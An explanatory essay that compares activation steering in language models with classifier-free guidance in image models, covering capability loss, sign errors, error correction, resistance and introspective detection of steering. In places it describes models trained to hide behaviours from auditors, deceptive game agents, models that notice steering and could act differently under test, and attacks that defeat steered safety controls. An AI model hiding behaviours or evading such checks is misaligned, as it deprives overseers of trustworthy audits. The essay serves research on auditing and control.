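AI laboratories have studied steering both to test models and to control them. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether steering individual features could reduce social bias, and found that it also reduced the model's capabilities. In 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways to make deliberately dishonest models tell the truth. According to Herbster and colleagues, steering had only a weak effect in that study and fine-tuning did better. Steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by 15% there, compared with 60% for StTP.

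An auditor can accept more damage to a model's replies than a company steering its public chatbot can, because a clumsy reply is still useful if it reveals a hidden problem. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), tests this use by having an AI investigator look for hidden behaviours in models trained not to disclose them. The investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, and 83% to 91% with Herbster and colleagues' tool. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new rules and better training examples. Their honesty vector came from the original model, before anyone had trained it to hide anything, so a developer could prepare one in advance and use it to audit later versions.

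Capability damage can still mislead an auditor who measures honesty indirectly. Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in the game Among Us, who win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers attribute this to honesty because, they argue, these methods don't measurably reduce capability. But StTP lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of those impostors may have lost by playing badly. StMP lowered the score by only about 3 points, so its result is better evidence that honesty caused the change.

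## Where the argument from analogy fails

The case for borrowing remedies from image research rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Guidance and steering both amplify a contrast, namely the difference that a prompt or a behaviour makes.
2. Both leave the network to process the altered state.
3. Their failures have similar causes.
4. Remedies that work for guidance should therefore work for steering.

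All three premises are partly true, but the conclusion holds for a given remedy only if the similarity extends to what that remedy acts on.

### The contrast behind each push

CFG uses the image in progress to recompute its difference, so a larger γ always pushes the prediction the way the prompt is already moving it. A fixed vector built from other texts may push the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the standard difference-of-means vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding it produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. No rule for choosing γ would fix this if applied to α, because a higher α makes the error worse.

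The best reply to the argument from analogy is that researchers can design better steering interventions. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained small models to imitate this pattern by setting a steering coefficient for each token, and this worked better than standard steering.

*DIAL* (2026) uses text CFG as the teacher. For a request such as "How do vaccines work?" and an instruction such as "Keep it short", CFG strengthens or weakens the instruction's effect on each next-token prediction. A small adapter network learns to edit the hidden states at one layer so that the model produces the guided probabilities when given only the request. Training covers values of γ from 0.5 to 2 and uses text generated by the steered model.

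In Gemma-2-9B, the score for expressing a requested concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose smoothly from 0.20 at γ = 0.5 to 1.42 at γ = 2. The overall AxBench score on new concepts was 1.036 with the adapter, 1.060 with prompting and 1.115 with CFG. This is the closest link so far between the two fields because it gives steering a strength setting with the same meaning as γ.

However, the adapter only partly imitates CFG. On checkable instructions, a version trained on more kinds of instruction reached 53.8% accuracy without a prompt, compared with 72.8% for prompting and 78.0% for CFG at its best setting. High settings of the adapter can also make text less coherent, as CFG does above γ = 2.

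### What the network learned to process

An image model trained for CFG learns to make both of the predictions that guidance combines, but most language models have never processed a hidden state with a vector added to it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that such a state almost surely matches none that a prompt could produce, and that even if the vector is designed to force a match at one token, the match fails at the next.

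This difference is real but smaller than it looks. Image models learn the two predictions separately, and ordinary training doesn't show them images produced by extrapolating from them. Strong guidance can therefore also give the model unfamiliar inputs, which is how Chidambaram and colleagues explain some distorted pictures. Image models still have an advantage because their training adds random noise at every level, so they learn to handle a wide region around real images, whereas a language model's hidden states come only from actual text.

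A developer could instead train the language model to be steerable. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this from the start of training with MANCELLE-3B. They split the training text into segments and used a sparse autoencoder to list features that were present or absent in each one. A separate encoder processes the list, and the part of the model that generates text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. The list helps predict the upcoming text, so the model learns to rely on it, and a user can then steer the model by changing the list.

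This is closer to how an image model learns to use a prompt than to ordinary steering. MANCELLE-3B expressed requested concepts about as strongly as a prompted Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on over 20 times as much text, but MANCELLE's replies were worse overall. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a model of similar size and training and 57.0% for Qwen.

The method can't help with existing models, and it didn't train the model to handle every kind of altered state. When Castillo and colleagues added opposing vectors directly to the hidden states, the method's steering weakened about as much as ordinary steering did.

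### Correcting or compounding the push

A later step of image sampling can reduce an earlier error, but a language model can't revise a token it has already written. The model also caches each token's attention data to avoid recomputing it, so changes caused by steering stay in the cache after the steering stops.

Later layers can partly correct a push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states at an early layer of six models and measured the change near the last layer. Small rotations had little effect. But the models tolerated less rotation towards a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than towards a mixture of two. The limit of tolerance roughly followed

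(push along A / limit for A)^p + (push along B / limit for B)^p = 1

If p = 2, mixing two directions makes no difference. The fitted p was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for difference-of-means directions. With p = 2.3 and equal limits, an even mixture must be about 5% larger than a push along one concept to have the same effect. The difference is small, but it means later layers correct least in the directions that steering uses.

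*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effect of ordinary steering can grow across both layers and tokens. Its method avoids this by editing the attention cache once, after the model has read the prompt.

The effect could build up across tokens. In a simplified example, steering shifts every token by 1, and each token also picks up half the average shift of the tokens before it.

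| Token | Steering every token | Steering only the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| 101 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

If each token picks up half the average shift of earlier tokens, continuous steering produces a shift that approaches twice the intended size. If each token picked up the full average, the shift would grow without limit. Its size therefore depends on how strongly earlier tokens affect later ones, which probably varies with the model and the vector. Herbster and colleagues saw repetition rise over ten turns of conversation, which suggests that the shift does compound.

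The effect of steering only the first token fades in this calculation, but the brief pushes that Zhu and Zhu tested had lasting effects on behaviour.

Developers can restore some ability to revise. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes an earlier method that monitors hidden states as the model writes, then goes back and regenerates tokens when steering seems necessary. This takes extra computation, and it works only if the user hasn't yet seen the text.

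### Models that resist steering

A language model can also correct itself by writing that it has made a mistake. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this by asking models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

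Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models, and none of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These corrections were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weaker steering rarely took the model off topic, while stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

A model can notice the problem just by reading the text, without any awareness of the steering. When given the off-topic opening, an unsteered copy of the model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. Continued steering made correction harder, with the steered model trying in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeding about half the time.

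The steered model stayed on topic better after it restarted. Text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 with no opening. The model's own correction may be more useful text than the supplied opening, or it may trigger some internal change.

A model's resistance to steering could protect it from harmful steering, but it could also undo a safety intervention. Instructing a model to get back on track when it went off topic raised the rate of successful correction to 14.8%, so an ordinary system prompt might affect how well steering works. None of these tests involved steering towards refusal or honesty. A steered refusal still addresses the user's request, so the model may be less likely to restart its answer than after a sudden change of topic.

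### Models that detect steering

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can detect activation steering before it shows in their text. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, added a concept vector to their activations in some trials, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It did best at strengths of 2 and 4, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. At lower strengths it often noticed nothing, and at higher strengths its replies were dominated by the concept or garbled.

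Tests of whether a model can detect an injected vector can mislead if the vector simply makes the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions, but *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this bias explained all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. In one setting, the vector raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small models.

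Hahami and colleagues then ran a test in which a general bias towards answering "yes" couldn't explain success. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The model identified the sentence with up to 88% accuracy when the injection was at an early layer, compared with 10% by chance, but accuracy fell to chance for injections at later layers. Even a small model can therefore use some information about an injection, though it can't reliably say whether one occurred.

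Training affects a model's ability to detect steering vectors injected into its activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the chat-trained Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 with no false alarms. Before chat training, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Removing the refusal direction from the chat model raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, so an edit meant to change refusals can also change how readily a model reports steering.

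In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect injected concepts. Training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate on new concepts from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms. But in Gemma 2 9B, the trained model almost always missed vectors that pointed in directions unlike those used in training.

The trained models were also easier to steer. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave the intended wrong answer 21.2% of the time before training and 34.8% after. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original model's replies were incoherent. The trained model stayed fluent but often gave the wrong answer. Training on steered states can therefore prevent breakdown without making a model resistant to steering. The training also raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without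 steering.

Detection matters to auditors because a model that notices steering could behave differently during a test. Steering can also change how a model explains its own words. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply, the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for bread before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

These tests don't carry over to ordinary image generators, which produce pictures and can't answer questions about their internal state. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses concept injection in models that read images, but those models answer in text. The closest thing to resistance in an image generator may be the path Chidambaram and colleagues describe, in which an overguided sample swings past its class and then returns. The return follows from the model's ordinary noise predictions and doesn't require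 the model to detect guidance. A researcher could look for detection by training a probe to tell from a generator's hidden states whether earlier steps had used guidance.

### Similar failures with different causes

Breakdown is the failure most likely to have the same cause in diffusion models and language models, because a large push can give either kind of network unfamiliar inputs. Luo and colleagues adapted a correction from image editing, and it made steered text more fluent at the same concept strength.

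Other failures look similar in image and language models but have different causes. Overguided images become alike partly because guidance favours images that come from starting noise near zero. A language model's replies to different requests can become alike because strong steering outweighs the prompt. An ordinary language model has no starting noise, so a remedy that changes the starting noise can't be applied to it.

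Steering can also fail because of resistance, where the model switches away from the steered answer partway through, even though the vector has the right direction and a suitable strength. Image research on guidance strength does not estimate how often this happens.

### Average quality and rare failures

Even a remedy that transfers may not be good enough for safety. Someone who wants a picture can generate four and keep the best. If half of all pictures are bad and the failures are independent, all four will be bad only one time in 16. Average measures such as FID suit this use well.

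A safety control has to work every time. If it fails on 1% of one million harmful requests, the model gives 10,000 harmful replies. An attacker can also discard failed attempts and try again, just as an image user discards bad samples. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply.

Small tests can't rule out rare failures. If a steered model refuses all of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even that result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for unusual ones.

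Castillo and colleagues tested steering against such a search. A language model wrote extra text for each request, meant to remove the steered concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while two stronger models steered by prompts kept 26% and 19%. Much of this gap may come from training on steered examples, because a more comparable model with that training kept 85% when steered by a prompt. The separate control channel seemed to matter more against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated 2 of 37 steered concepts in MANCELLE-3B and 21 of 47 in the comparison model.

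These results are encouraging for steering that a model learns during training. But 2 of 37 is a failure rate of about 5%, and the tests covered general concepts, not refusals of dangerous requests.

The standards differ because the controls have different purposes, not because one model produces images and the other text. A company that must keep its image generator from producing illegal pictures can't rely on average quality either, while someone who steers a chatbot towards a cheerful style can ask for another reply. Image experiments that attack a safety method, as Choi and colleagues did with prompts optimised to produce nudity, are therefore more relevant to refusal steering than experiments that look for the γ with the best FID.
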